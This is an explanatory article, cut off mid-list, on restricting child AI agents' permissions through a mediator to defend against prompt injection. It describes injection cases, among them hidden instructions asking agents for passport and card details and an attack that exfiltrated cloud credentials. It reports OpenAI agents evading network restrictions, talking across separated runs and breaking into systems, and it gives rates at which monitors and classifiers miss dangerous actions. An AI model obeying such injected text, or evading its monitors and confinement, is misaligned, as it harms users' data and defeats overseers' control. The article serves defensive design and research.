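# Giving child AI agents fewer permissions than their parent, and the mediator that enforces the limits

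## Why split a task between agents with different permissions

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools. The model only produces text. A tool is ordinary software that uses some of that text to do something, such as fetch a web page, read a file, send an email or charge a card. A surrounding program runs the tool, gives the model the result and lets it choose the next step, repeating this until the task ends. The model's context is everything it is given at a particular step, including the user's request, the developer's instructions and the results of earlier steps.

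Agents can also hand work to other agents. The agent that holds the user's task is the parent, and an agent it creates for a sub-task is a child. Many developers call them the "orchestrator" and "subagent" instead. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's programming agent, describes the usual form. The child is a separate instance of the model with its own context. It starts without the parent's conversation history and returns only its result. Children can hold different permissions, so one may only read files while another may edit them. Most of the guide's reasons for creating a child concern convenience, such as keeping a long search from cluttering the parent's context or running several searches at once.

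The same arrangement can protect the user's data, provided the child has fewer permissions than the parent and a component outside both agents, called the mediator, enforces the limits. The mediator creates the child and checks the child's accesses and messages.

For example, a parent agent that plans a trip needs the traveller's passport number, payment card, home address and calendar to book anything, but searching for a ticket requires none of these. The parent can therefore give the search to a child that knows only the route, dates and number of travellers (Lisbon to Oslo, 3 to 10 May, two adults) and can reach only a handful of fare sites. The child's grant is the full list of data, operations, destinations, budget and time that the mediator allows it.

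### Prompt injection and the three-part danger

Splitting a task this way is a defence against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the problem to the way language models work. They are useful because they follow instructions in plain language, but they receive the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party, unlike jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk a model out of its own rules. For example, a fare site might include a line in white type on a white background telling any AI assistant to enter the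 traveller's passport number and card details to see the discounted price.

The third party can be an established company. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer found in early December 2026 that the Chinese cloud provider was answering routine queries with a 7,153-byte block of English addressed to his AI agent, with requests for the computer's login name, an email address, the public IP address, the agent's task and operating instructions, and the tools it could use. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. Nothing suggests that any agent complied. But the response came over a connection with a valid certificate for the provider's own domain, so restricting an agent to reputable services would not have kept it out. In the trip example, a fare site on the child's approved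 list can likewise carry hostile instructions.

An injection does serious harm only when the agent has the means to carry it out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An injection can make an agent with all three fetch the user's secrets and send them to whoever wrote the injection. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three in the same session should work only under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers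 actions that change state without leaking data, such as buying the wrong ticket.

A single agent planning the trip has everything on both lists. It reads fare sites, holds the passport number and sends requests across the web. After the split, the child reads the sites and sends the requests, while the parent keeps the passport number and the power to pay but no longer opens the sites. However, the return value, which is what the child sends back, can still carry text from a fare site into the parent's context.

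Meta's own example of a travel assistant instead keeps web search and private data in one agent and restricts that agent's actions. A person must confirm every reservation or payment, and the agent may not visit web addresses that it has put together itself. This also satisfies the rule, but it relies on the user's attention, which is an unreliable safeguard. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a programming agent and, partway through, received one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. A traveller asked once to approve a card payment may well look more carefully than a programmer clicking through a long session, but a design that needs fewer approvals still has an advantage.

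Creating a child agent does not by itself provide protection. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack, also described by Willison, on Google's programming tool Antigravity. A web page disguised as a technical guide hid instructions in one-pixel type. The main agent read them, collected cloud credentials from the user's files, and had its browser subagent open a URL on the attacker's site that contained the credentials. The parent had both read the hostile page and held the secrets, and the child could send them out. A useful split has to keep untrusted content, secrets and the ability to send data out separate from one another.

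### Whether better models make the split unnecessary

Models have become much harder to attack with prompt injection, which raises the question of whether the problem is going away. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) cites benchmark results from July 2026. Against Anthropic's Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent with up to fifteen. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 3.1 and 20.0 percent of the time. The Decoder adds that browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In an outside evaluation that Willison cites, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in "auto mode", where an automatic check replaces most of the user's approvals.

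These are large improvements, but even a low success rate matters when an attack reaches many agents. If the 0.2 percent figure carried over to real fare pages, one poisoned page that 10,000 such agents read would succeed against about twenty of them. Developers also choose the model for each child separately, and they have reason to give routine searches to a weaker one. Attacks on Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, succeeded within fifteen attempts 43.9 percent of the time. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that same month.

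After reporting the 720 failures, Willison asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack that might still work, in which a software package tells the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup step that steals the data. He responded by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Schneier goes further and holds that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that a different model architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The case for splitting a task holds either way, because present models still have some chance of failure that the user cannot measure in advance.

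Splitting a task also has drawbacks. Anthropic's guide warns that each child uses extra tokens and puts a layer between the user and the work, and it recommends a single agent for small jobs or for steps that depend closely on one another. A mediator adds engineering work. These additions are hard to justify for an agent that holds no secrets and can't buy anything, but easier to justify for one that has a passport number and a payment card.

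### Older forms of the same idea

The underlying principle was established in computer security long before language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic account of least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an attack or an error. The paper's glossary also defines "propagation", which occurs when someone with authorised access to an object authorises another in turn, as a parent agent does when it equips a child.

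*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a well-known example of the danger of leaving too much authority in one place. A compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one to use.

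A trip agent that does everything is in the compiler's position, because it carries the traveller's authority to pay and also acts on text from a fare site. The card works whether the traveller or the site's text prompted the payment. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says of companies that a valid credential may open a system without settling which actions its holder may take there. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both names an object and authorises its use, so that a program has to show which authority it is using. Splitting the task is a blunter remedy. It gives the child that reads the fare site no authority over the card, so no one can trick that child into paying with it.

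The closest precedent for the whole design is OpenSSH, the widely used software for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server program ran with full control of the machine while it processed data from strangers, so a single programming error could give an attacker that control. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the program into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged child that handles all network traffic. Until the user has logged in, the child runs under an otherwise unused identity and has access to an empty directory in place of the file system. For privileged operations, it sends requests to the monitor, which checks each one against a table of what is allowed at that stage and shuts down if the request is forbidden. The monitor provides signatures on request but never gives the child the server's private signing key.

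After the split, about two thirds of OpenSSH's lines of code ran without special privilege. Provos and colleagues reviewed earlier security holes in OpenSSH and concluded that the split would have contained them. One of these holes was in an outside compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Logins took almost the same time as before. OpenSSH's documentation now describes the separation as mandatory.

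The analogy between OpenSSH and agents holds only partly. In OpenSSH, the privileged parent is also the monitor, a small program with fixed behaviour. The parent in the trip example is a language model that text can steer, so the mediator has to be separate from both agents. The two halves of OpenSSH also exchange short requests of numbered types, which the monitor can check strictly, while parent and child agents exchange prose, which is harder to check.

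### What the attacker can do, and what the user should keep

Provos and colleagues assumed that an attacker could gain complete control of the unprivileged child. The same assumption suits agents, because once a child agent reads text written by an attacker, the attacker may choose every tool call the child makes and every word it returns. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies this stance to agents in general. It treats the model as an untrusted component, makes no assumption about how well the model resists manipulation, and aims to block prohibited actions whatever their cause.

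That last clause includes failures that involve no outside attacker. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents were running in internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared software package service to get around network restrictions and to communicate between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A designer should therefore expect a child agent to probe the mediator as well as the fare sites.

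The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for any guarantee to hold. It includes the mediator, the operating system beneath it and the isolation around each agent. The parent starts out acting for the user, but it is a model too, and nothing ensures that it will still do so after reading what the child returns.

The user wants the split to protect both secrecy and integrity. Secrecy means that withheld data does not reach the child or the outside world, and integrity means that untrusted content does not decide what the parent does. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and denial of use, and the first two correspond closely to failures of secrecy and integrity. If the passport number turns up on an attacker's server, secrecy has failed. If the child reports that the cheapest fare requires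 a bank transfer to an unknown account, and the parent makes the transfer, integrity has failed although no secret has leaked. A failure of integrity can also lead to a failure of secrecy, because an attacker who can steer the parent can tell it to send the passport number.

Neither guarantee ensures a good ticket, because a hijacked child can still return nothing, waste its budget or report false prices. Provos and colleagues likewise do not address denial of service, and Meta says its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer.

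### The argument in eight premises

The argument for splitting a task is that an attacker who fully controls the child still cannot get the data the parent withheld or decide what the parent does. This argument depends on eight premises.

1. Every access passes the mediator. If the ticket child can open a connection that the mediator never sees, the limits in its grant have no force.

2. The child starts with nothing except what the mediator gives it. A child that begins with a copy of the parent's context, files or logged-in browser has the passport number before the first check takes place.

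3. The child's grant lies within the parent's. Suppose the child could charge an employer's travel account and the parent could not. Anyone able to steer the parent could then spend the employer's money by way of the child, much as Tymshare's user reached the billing file through the compiler.

4. The grant is no wider than the sub-task needs. A full copy of the parent's permissions would satisfy premise 3 and protect nothing.

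5. The task message, in which the parent tells the child what to do, carries no withheld data. The mediator may block the calendar, but a parent that writes "they must be back by the 10th for a hospital appointment" has disclosed the entry anyway.

6. The child reaches only permitted destinations. Even a well-chosen grant contains something private, since the route and dates show when the travellers will be away. Provos and colleagues could not stop a hijacked child from opening local network connections and recommended a separate tool to restrict it.

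7. The return value cannot steer the parent. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, ask that one agent's message remain a bounded contribution and not become an unverified control signal for another. Some designs, such as the Dual LLM pattern, keep the child's text out of the parent's context altogether.

8. Several children together do not regain what each of them lacks. A second child might fill in a visa form offline, with the passport number and no web access. If it shares a folder with the ticket child, private data and a route to the outside have met again.

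The split can still limit the damage when one premise fails. If the child can reach any site but holds only the route and dates, the attacker learns only those. If the passport number slips into the task message but the child can reach only three fare sites, the number can't go beyond those sites unless one of them is hostile or passes data on. Less protection remains if premise 7 fails. A parent that obeys the child's text already holds the passport number and the card, so only the mediator's limits on the parent can stop the attack.

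The premises also differ in how far a program can check them. Premise 3 requires comparing two lists of permissions, which a program can do once someone has written the lists down precisely. Premises 4 and 5 require judging what a ticket search needs and what a sentence reveals. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies translating such judgements into rules that a machine can enforce as an open research problem.

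## What the mediator must control, and how far it can be trusted

Premise 1 requires every access by the child to pass through the mediator. Operating-system designers faced the same requirement, and in a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a component that meets it, the reference monitor. It must have three properties. It must run on every access, which Saltzer and Schroeder later called complete mediation. The programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it. It must also be small enough for people to verify. A small program has fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed, which matters for any part of the trusted computing base.

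Neither agent in the trip example can fill this role. The child fails the tampering requirement, because the mediator exists to handle the case where text from a fare site controls the child. The parent acts for the traveller and wrote the child's instructions, but it fails all three requirements. It knows only what the child reports, so it would never learn of a script that the child wrote to contact a fourth site. Text in the child's return value can steer it. It is also a large language model, which no one can verify the way they can verify a list of permitted addresses.

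Models also do poorly at policing their own actions. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instructed Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each of them judge 150 proposed actions five times. Together they permitted 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations. That figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, because Jing assumes an unattended agent would grant its own request. It would be lower with a person there to answer. The models gave the same verdict in all five runs for only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the cases. Having two agents check each other does not help much. According to an industry analysis Jing cites, separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents can approve their own by routing them through one another.

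The mediator acts at four points. At creation, it builds the child's environment and records the grant. Each time the child requests access, the mediator compares the request with the grant before anything takes effect. When the child sends something back, the mediator inspects it before the parent reads it. At termination, the mediator stops the child's processes, cancels its credentials and discards any pending requests.

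Termination is easy to overlook. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a child can keep working after its parent has changed the plan, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the traveller moves the trip to June, a queued reservation request could still go out for the May dates.

### Where the mediator can stand

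Whether the mediator catches every access depends on where it intercepts the child. Existing systems mainly do so at the tool call, the web request or the operating system boundary.

A mediator at the tool call is part of the program that runs the agent, and it reads each call before executing it. It receives the tool's name and arguments, such as a flight search from Lisbon to Oslo on 3 May, so precise rules are easy to write. Progent, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, tests conditions on the arguments of each call and requires approval before its policy can expand. But the mediator covers only the tools it knows about. If one of those tools runs code, the child can write a script whose connections never appear as tool calls. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KAIROS* that complete mediation at this level is an assumption about how someone has set up the agent,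 not something the mechanism ensures. The assumption may be sound for a ticket child with a single search tool and no way to run code, but it is not sound for a programming agent.

A child that operates a browser is also hard to write rules for, because its tools are clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about where on the screen it may click is useless as a security policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the HTTP requests the browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks, its action reaches the site as one of these requests, which rules can identify by what it does. The site's developers supply information about what the requests mean. On a fare site, the mediator could then allow the request that searches for flights and refuse the one that submits passenger details.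 This approach depends on sites supplying that information, and it does not control what the child does with files.

At the operating-system boundary, the mediator observes file operations and network traffic, whichever tool or script produced them. It misses little, but much of the meaning is lost. A rule at this level can refer to a path, a destination or the data in a request, but not to the role that each argument plays in a tool. Hempel and colleagues call this the semantic gap. Several paths can also lead to the same file, so ZTAC, another system in the survey, works out which object a request refers to before it decides, and checks again at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

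Jing measured how much the lower layer adds. The design in Jing's paper has four roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor later reviews the log. The planner can submit an action as a typed record with a named operation and full file paths. The gate then doesn't have to interpret a shell command, whose meaning an attacker can disguise in many ways.

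The benchmark contains 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberately broken set-ups. Jing measured attack success on the 117 disguised actions that could run. The disguises included alternative names for a protected file, links that lead to it, and Python code in place of a shell command.

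| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% |
| Full design inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The last step comes entirely from the sandbox, which restricts where the agent's processes can write. In a separate test with the real sandbox, 45 of 88 attacks went from refused to executed when the sandbox was removed, and none went the other way. The 7.7 percent figure comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. Rerunning 66 attacks against the real sandbox gave 7.6 percent, although many individual cases came out differently. In one of them, the agent deleted a file outside its workspace because the sandbox did not restrict deletions on a different disk volume.

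The sandboxed design also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 percent. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 5 to 22 percent. The gate refused none of them. All six failed because the sandbox blocked writing to the temporary folder, which the gate permitted. A trip mediator with checks at two levels should therefore derive both sets of rules from a single grant, or the child will run into refusals that nobody intended.

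Jing's results also bear on Anderson's third requirement. The whole layer is 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, which one person can read in a day, yet running the benchmark revealed four defects that design review had missed. One let an agent obtain approval for a file, replace the file's contents and then run it, because the approval covered only the description of the action. Another let an agent use the same approval twice. Approvals now cover the exact bytes that will run and expire after one use. The log also lost 31 percent of its entries when eight processes wrote to it at once, until Jing added a lock. A mediator that supervises several children would also have to handle simultaneous writes.

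### Holding an action until its consequences are visible

Most mediators must permit or refuse each action when the agent proposes it. Kairos, a system by Hempel and colleagues, can also hold the action and decide later.

The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine that has its own operating-system kernel and is separated from the host computer by the processor's hardware. It connects to the outside through three channels: the files in the working folder, the network, and the terminal, which carries the task in and the answer out. A monitor on the host controls the file and network channels. When the agent changes a file, Kairos writes the change to a separate layer on top of the folder. The agent sees the new version, but the user's real folder doesn't change.

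For each outgoing action, the monitor works through a short policy written by the person who deploys it:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the action, such as its destination or the command it runs, come from a trusted source, and the destination has clearance for any sensitive data in it, the monitor releases it.
3. Otherwise, the monitor holds it.

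The agent keeps working while an action is on hold. If it has sent a request that only needs a confirmation, it receives a placeholder reply. Later actions that depend on the held one wait too. A judge decides whether to approve these actions before any of them can take effect outside the machine. The judge is a language model by default but can be a person. It receives the user's task, the sequence of events and the origin of each value. If it approves, Kairos applies the staged file changes and sends the waiting requests. If it refuses, Kairos discards them and informs the agent, because the monitor cannot erase the episode from the agent's context.

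Hempel and colleagues illustrate the benefit of holding an action with a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever a programmer saves a version of a project. An agent is setting up a project from a malicious guide that includes a step to install a hook. At that moment the monitor can observe only a file being written, and legitimate projects install hooks too. Refusing the write would break those projects, while permitting it would leave the hook in place even if the monitor later blocked whatever the hook tried to do. Kairos instead holds the file while the agent continues. When the agent saves a version, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. The monitor refuses that request, and the judge uses the attempt as evidence to discard the hook. In general, being able to hold an action, rather than only permit or refuse it, lets a monitor consider what happens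 next as well as what has happened so far.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office tasks and 629 attempts at prompt injection, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. With no attack present, the agent completed 85.1 percent of its tasks, about the same as the 82.7 percent it completed without any defence. When holding was switched off, the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have held. Attack success did not change measurably, so the security on this benchmark came from the fixed policy. Holding helped the agent finish its work, since it completed only 42.7 percent of its tasks without it.

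AgentDojo simulates its tools inside a program, so the researchers had to connect Kairos through an adapter, and these results do not cover the microVM. In separate speed measurements, the microVM added about two milliseconds to each file operation and about one millisecond to each request. Holding also works less well in long tasks. On a second benchmark with open-ended tasks, the agent kept 90 percent of its usefulness when it had to continue past one held action and 62 percent with two or more.

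A ticket child would benefit less from having its actions held than a programming agent does. A fare search consists mostly of fetches, and the child needs the content of each page before it can continue, so the monitor must decide on every fetch before the request leaves. Holding would suit the parent's reservation better, because the reservation can wait. Kairos also does not check the agent's final answer, since Hempel and colleagues exclude harm that text alone could do. A child's final answer is what it returns to its parent, so it needs a separate check.

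### Fixed rules or a model as judge

Kairos combines fixed rules with a language model, and people disagree about how much a mediator should rely on the model. Christodorescu and colleagues object to having a model in the trusted computing base at all. Suppose a model acts as the monitor and correctly denies 99 percent of unauthorised requests. An attacker will look for the 1 percent it allows. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 69 attempts would give the attacker an even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, which probably favours the attacker, who can search for a wording that works and reuse it. A processor that refuses to run code from a protected region of memory has no such error rate. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a probabilistic base.

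The usual reply is that fixed rules miss what the user intends. Many developers write security instructions for Claude Code in plain language. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines how many of these instructions the product's built-in permission rules could enforce. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6 percent, and human annotators' labels supported a lower figure. A permission rule can block a command, a file or a website, but an instruction such as "never commit secrets" concerns what a file contains, which permission rules don't inspect. In the trip example, a fixed rule can cap the fare at 400 euros and restrict payment to one airline, but it can't determine whether "book something sensible" allows a non-refundable ticket with an overnight layover at Frankfurt airport.

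Claude Code, a widely used product, has an auto mode that uses a model as the judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design. Fixed rules allow file reads and edits inside the project. A second model, the classifier, reviews all other actions, including web fetches and the creation of subagents. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier, and tool results so that content from a hostile page cannot reach it.

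The classifier runs when a parent gives a child a task and again when the child returns its result. The first check can block the handoff. The mediator has to catch an unauthorised task before the child starts, because the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the child, and any task would then look authorised. The second check is for cases where the task was harmless but the child encountered a hostile page while doing it. The classifier reviews everything the child did and, if something looks wrong, adds a warning to the result, which the parent still receives.

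The outbound check may deny while the return check only warns, probably because of timing. A denial before the child starts requires only one retry. By the time the child returns its result, its actions have taken effect, and discarding the result would waste finished work, perhaps over a false alarm. The weakness of a warning is that the parent still reads the suspect text and decides for itself what to believe.

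In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, which Anthropic treats as harmless. It missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. The classifier's fast first stage alone missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions and 1.8 percent of the attempted leaks, but it blocked 8.5 percent of harmless calls, and Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions.

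Newer figures measure different things. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study of paid testers, far more than the testers themselves had refused. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. It missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Neither result updates the 17 percent figure for overeager actions, where the difficulty is telling what the user agreed to.

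An outside test of that difficulty had much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine maintenance requests, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling a job. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent attempted 142 actions that the graders considered dangerous, and auto mode let 115 (81.0 percent) through. It also blocked 19.8 percent of the harmless actions. A language model did much of the grading behind these figures. The share of dangerous actions that get through in ordinary use today is probably lower, because the researchers designed the requests to be hard and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

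The classifier reviewed 91 of the dangerous actions and missed 64 of them. The other 51 dangerous actions never reached it because auto mode exempts some kinds of action from review, so a better classifier would not have stopped them. They are failures of complete mediation, the first of Anderson's requirements, and a designer can prevent them only by sending more kinds of action through review.

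A mediator can combine fixed rules with a model's judgement if the model cannot override the rules. In Kairos, the model acts as a judge that decides only on actions the fixed policy has held, and it cannot release anything a rule forbids. The policy alone released 83 percent of the actions in attack-free runs, so the judge had few decisions to make. When an attacker rewrote its injections over several rounds to get past Kairos, 8.8 percent succeeded, compared with 52.4 percent without a defence. The successes came in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

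Claude Code applies its checks in a similar order. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that a user's fixed deny rules block in every mode, and in auto mode Claude Code applies them before the classifier runs. The "hard denies" that Anthropic introduced in 2026 are categories of action that the classifier is designed never to approve. They give weaker protection than their name suggests, because the classifier can still let through a leak that it fails to recognise.

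For the trip, this order means fixed code should keep the passport number away from the child and restrict the child to its fare sites. A model could then judge smaller matters, such as whether a repeated search still serves the task. If hostile text on a fare page led the model to allow needless searches, the traveller would lose some time and money, but the child still could not get the passport number or leave its fare sites.

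### What a perfect mediator could guarantee

Even a mediator without defects has limits. Hempel and colleagues separate two properties that are easy to confuse. The first, confinement, means that every effect of the agent passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. Kairos guarantees confinement even if an attacker fully controls the agent, whatever the judge decides. The guarantee assumes that the monitor and the host work correctly, that the known channels are the only ones, and that the company running the model does not collude with the attacker. The second assumption fails if agents find an unknown channel, as the OpenAI agents did when they communicated through a shared package service. The third matters because the company receives everything in the agent's context.

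Authorisation means that the monitor releases only what it should. Kairos cannot guarantee this because it recognises sensitive data by matching text. An agent would get the passport number past the check if it encoded the number before putting it in a request to an approved site. Tracking data through a language model, which can rephrase it, remains unsolved.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, takes up the same question with proofs that a computer has checked. The traditional standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on private data. No useful trip agent could meet it, since a fare site has to learn the dates. Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Let Sec be the secrets in a run, Act the content that the attacker supplies,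 and Obs what the attacker observes. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the pair of secrets σ₁ and σ₂ when

Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

A pair of secrets leaks if the attacker can tell them apart while doing the same thing both times. The real agent is "relatively secure" if every pair that leaks from it also leaks from the reference agent. The travel dates leak from both agents, which is acceptable. If the real agent obeys injections and leaks a passport number that the reference agent doesn't, it is insecure.

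This definition covers which secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how much a single run reveals. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret code and tells them whether the guess is right. An injection that sends out the whole code would still count as secure, because an attacker facing the reference agent can also tell any two codes apart if they happen to guess one of them. Dongol offers a stricter version that excludes such cases.

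The main result, the fence theorem, is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if at the moment it first reads untrusted content the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The theorem covers injections that each make one call, a model that obeys them at times fixed in advance, and an attacker who observes the content and order of messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tools even slightly later is not enough, because an injection in a hostile email could act after the agent reads the email and before it loses its sending tool.

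A ticket child that never receives payment or email tools complies with this fence from the start. But the child's return value is untrusted content, so the fence would take away the parent's ability to pay as soon as the parent read it, and the traveller would get no ticket. Dongol notes that a monitor which denies everything is also secure in this sense, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

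User approval can solve this problem if it is specific. In one of Dongol's examples, the user's approval permits the next message, whatever it contains, so an injected message sent before the planned one can use up the approval and leak private data. If the approval covers only the exact message, the injected one fails. For the trip, the traveller should therefore approve a specific fare, flight and airline, and the mediator should refuse a payment that differs in any of them. Jing arrived at the same rule after an agent swapped a file between approval and execution. Even with exact approval, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether a private value matches the approved one.

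These proofs don't cover systems of several agents, or agents whose model chooses every step as it goes, which is how most agents work. They also don't cover injections that do harm without leaking anything, such as buying the wrong ticket for the trip. Finally, they leave out tools whose answer depends on the query, such as a fare site, because an attacker who runs such a tool could read the query and tailor the answer to it.

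Where the proofs apply, they rest on seven assumptions about how the software runs. One is complete mediation. Another is that refusals are silent, so an attacker learns nothing from a blocked request. A third concerns which sources count as trusted, and a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers does not. A fourth is that a new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content, including stored memory and the visible conversation.

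## What a child agent inherits when it is created

Premise 2 requires the child to start with only what the mediator gives it, but many agent programs pass parts of the parent's state to a child by default.

| State | What it could contain in the trip example |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | The passport number, if the traveller typed it into the chat, and any hostile text the parent has read |
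| Memory files | Notes from earlier sessions, such as the home address |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that name accounts, people or files |
| Credentials | Keys to the traveller's email or to the company that runs the model |
| Environment variables | Settings that one program hands to the programs it starts, often including passwords |
| Open sessions | A browser still logged in to an airline account with a saved card |
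| Files | A scan of the passport in a shared working folder |
| Tools | A payment function, or a command line that can read the files |

Conversation history, memory files and the system prompt can go straight into the child's context. Copying them can break both secrecy and integrity, because the child learns what the parent knows and may obey hostile text the parent has read. The other items give the child ways to obtain secrets or use the traveller's authority later, and a mediator that checks those accesses can still refuse them.

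### Copying the parent or starting empty

A program can create a child agent by copying the parent's state and removing what the child shouldn't have, or by starting with an empty state and adding what the child needs. If the designer forgets to remove something, the child keeps it and probably nobody notices, whereas forgetting to add something makes the child's task fail visibly. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended starting from no access for this reason, calling the principle "fail-safe defaults".

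Operating systems have long mixed the two approaches. Unix-like systems create a process, which is a running program with its own memory, in two steps. The fork operation copies the parent process, then exec replaces the copy's program and clears its memory. After both steps, the child still has its own copy of the parent's environment variables, may keep files that the parent had open, and uses the same file system.

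*Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs each AI agent as one of these processes, so the computer's hardware stops one agent from reading another's memory. Most agent frameworks keep all their agents in a single process, where only the framework's own code separates them. In Quine, the parent gives the child its task as a command-line argument, which goes into the child's system prompt, while material such as a fare page arrives through a different channel. Ke suggests only that this separation may reduce some prompt injection, since the model still reads both.

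Quine's children do inherit environment variables, however, and Quine agents also use these variables to store notes. An agent that is running out of context can save a summary of its progress there, restart itself with exec and carry on from the summary. If the trip agent's summary mentioned the passport number, every child it created afterwards would receive the number too. The children also share the file system unless someone restricts it. The paper is inconsistent about whether children inherit the conversation. Its diagram shows the child's context reset at creation, but according to one passage, children inherit the parent's "context history". A mediator built on processes would have to clear the environment variables, close open files and give each child its own view of the file system. Operating systems can do all of this, but they don't do it by default.

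### Three rules for parents and children

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) formally models what agents pass on. The agents form a tree with the main agent, a₀, at the root, so every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent a has a memory m(a), a role ρ(a), such as retrieval or verification, and a set of capabilities κ(a), such as creating or terminating other agents. The function τ maps each role to the tools, skills and outside services it may use.

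Every child also has a memory mode, which determines whether it inherits all of its parent's memory, a part that the parent selects, or none. Finally, children in the model are either session-based, which means they hold a continuing conversation over many turns, or task-oriented, which means they do one job and return the result. The ticket child is task-oriented.

Cai and colleagues then state three invariants, rules that a correct system never breaks. In each, agent a tries to terminate agent b or has created it.

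1. Termination scope: Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) and ((a, b) ∈ E or a = a₀), where E is the set of parent-child pairs. An agent may terminate another only if it has the capability to do so and is either the other's direct parent or the main agent.

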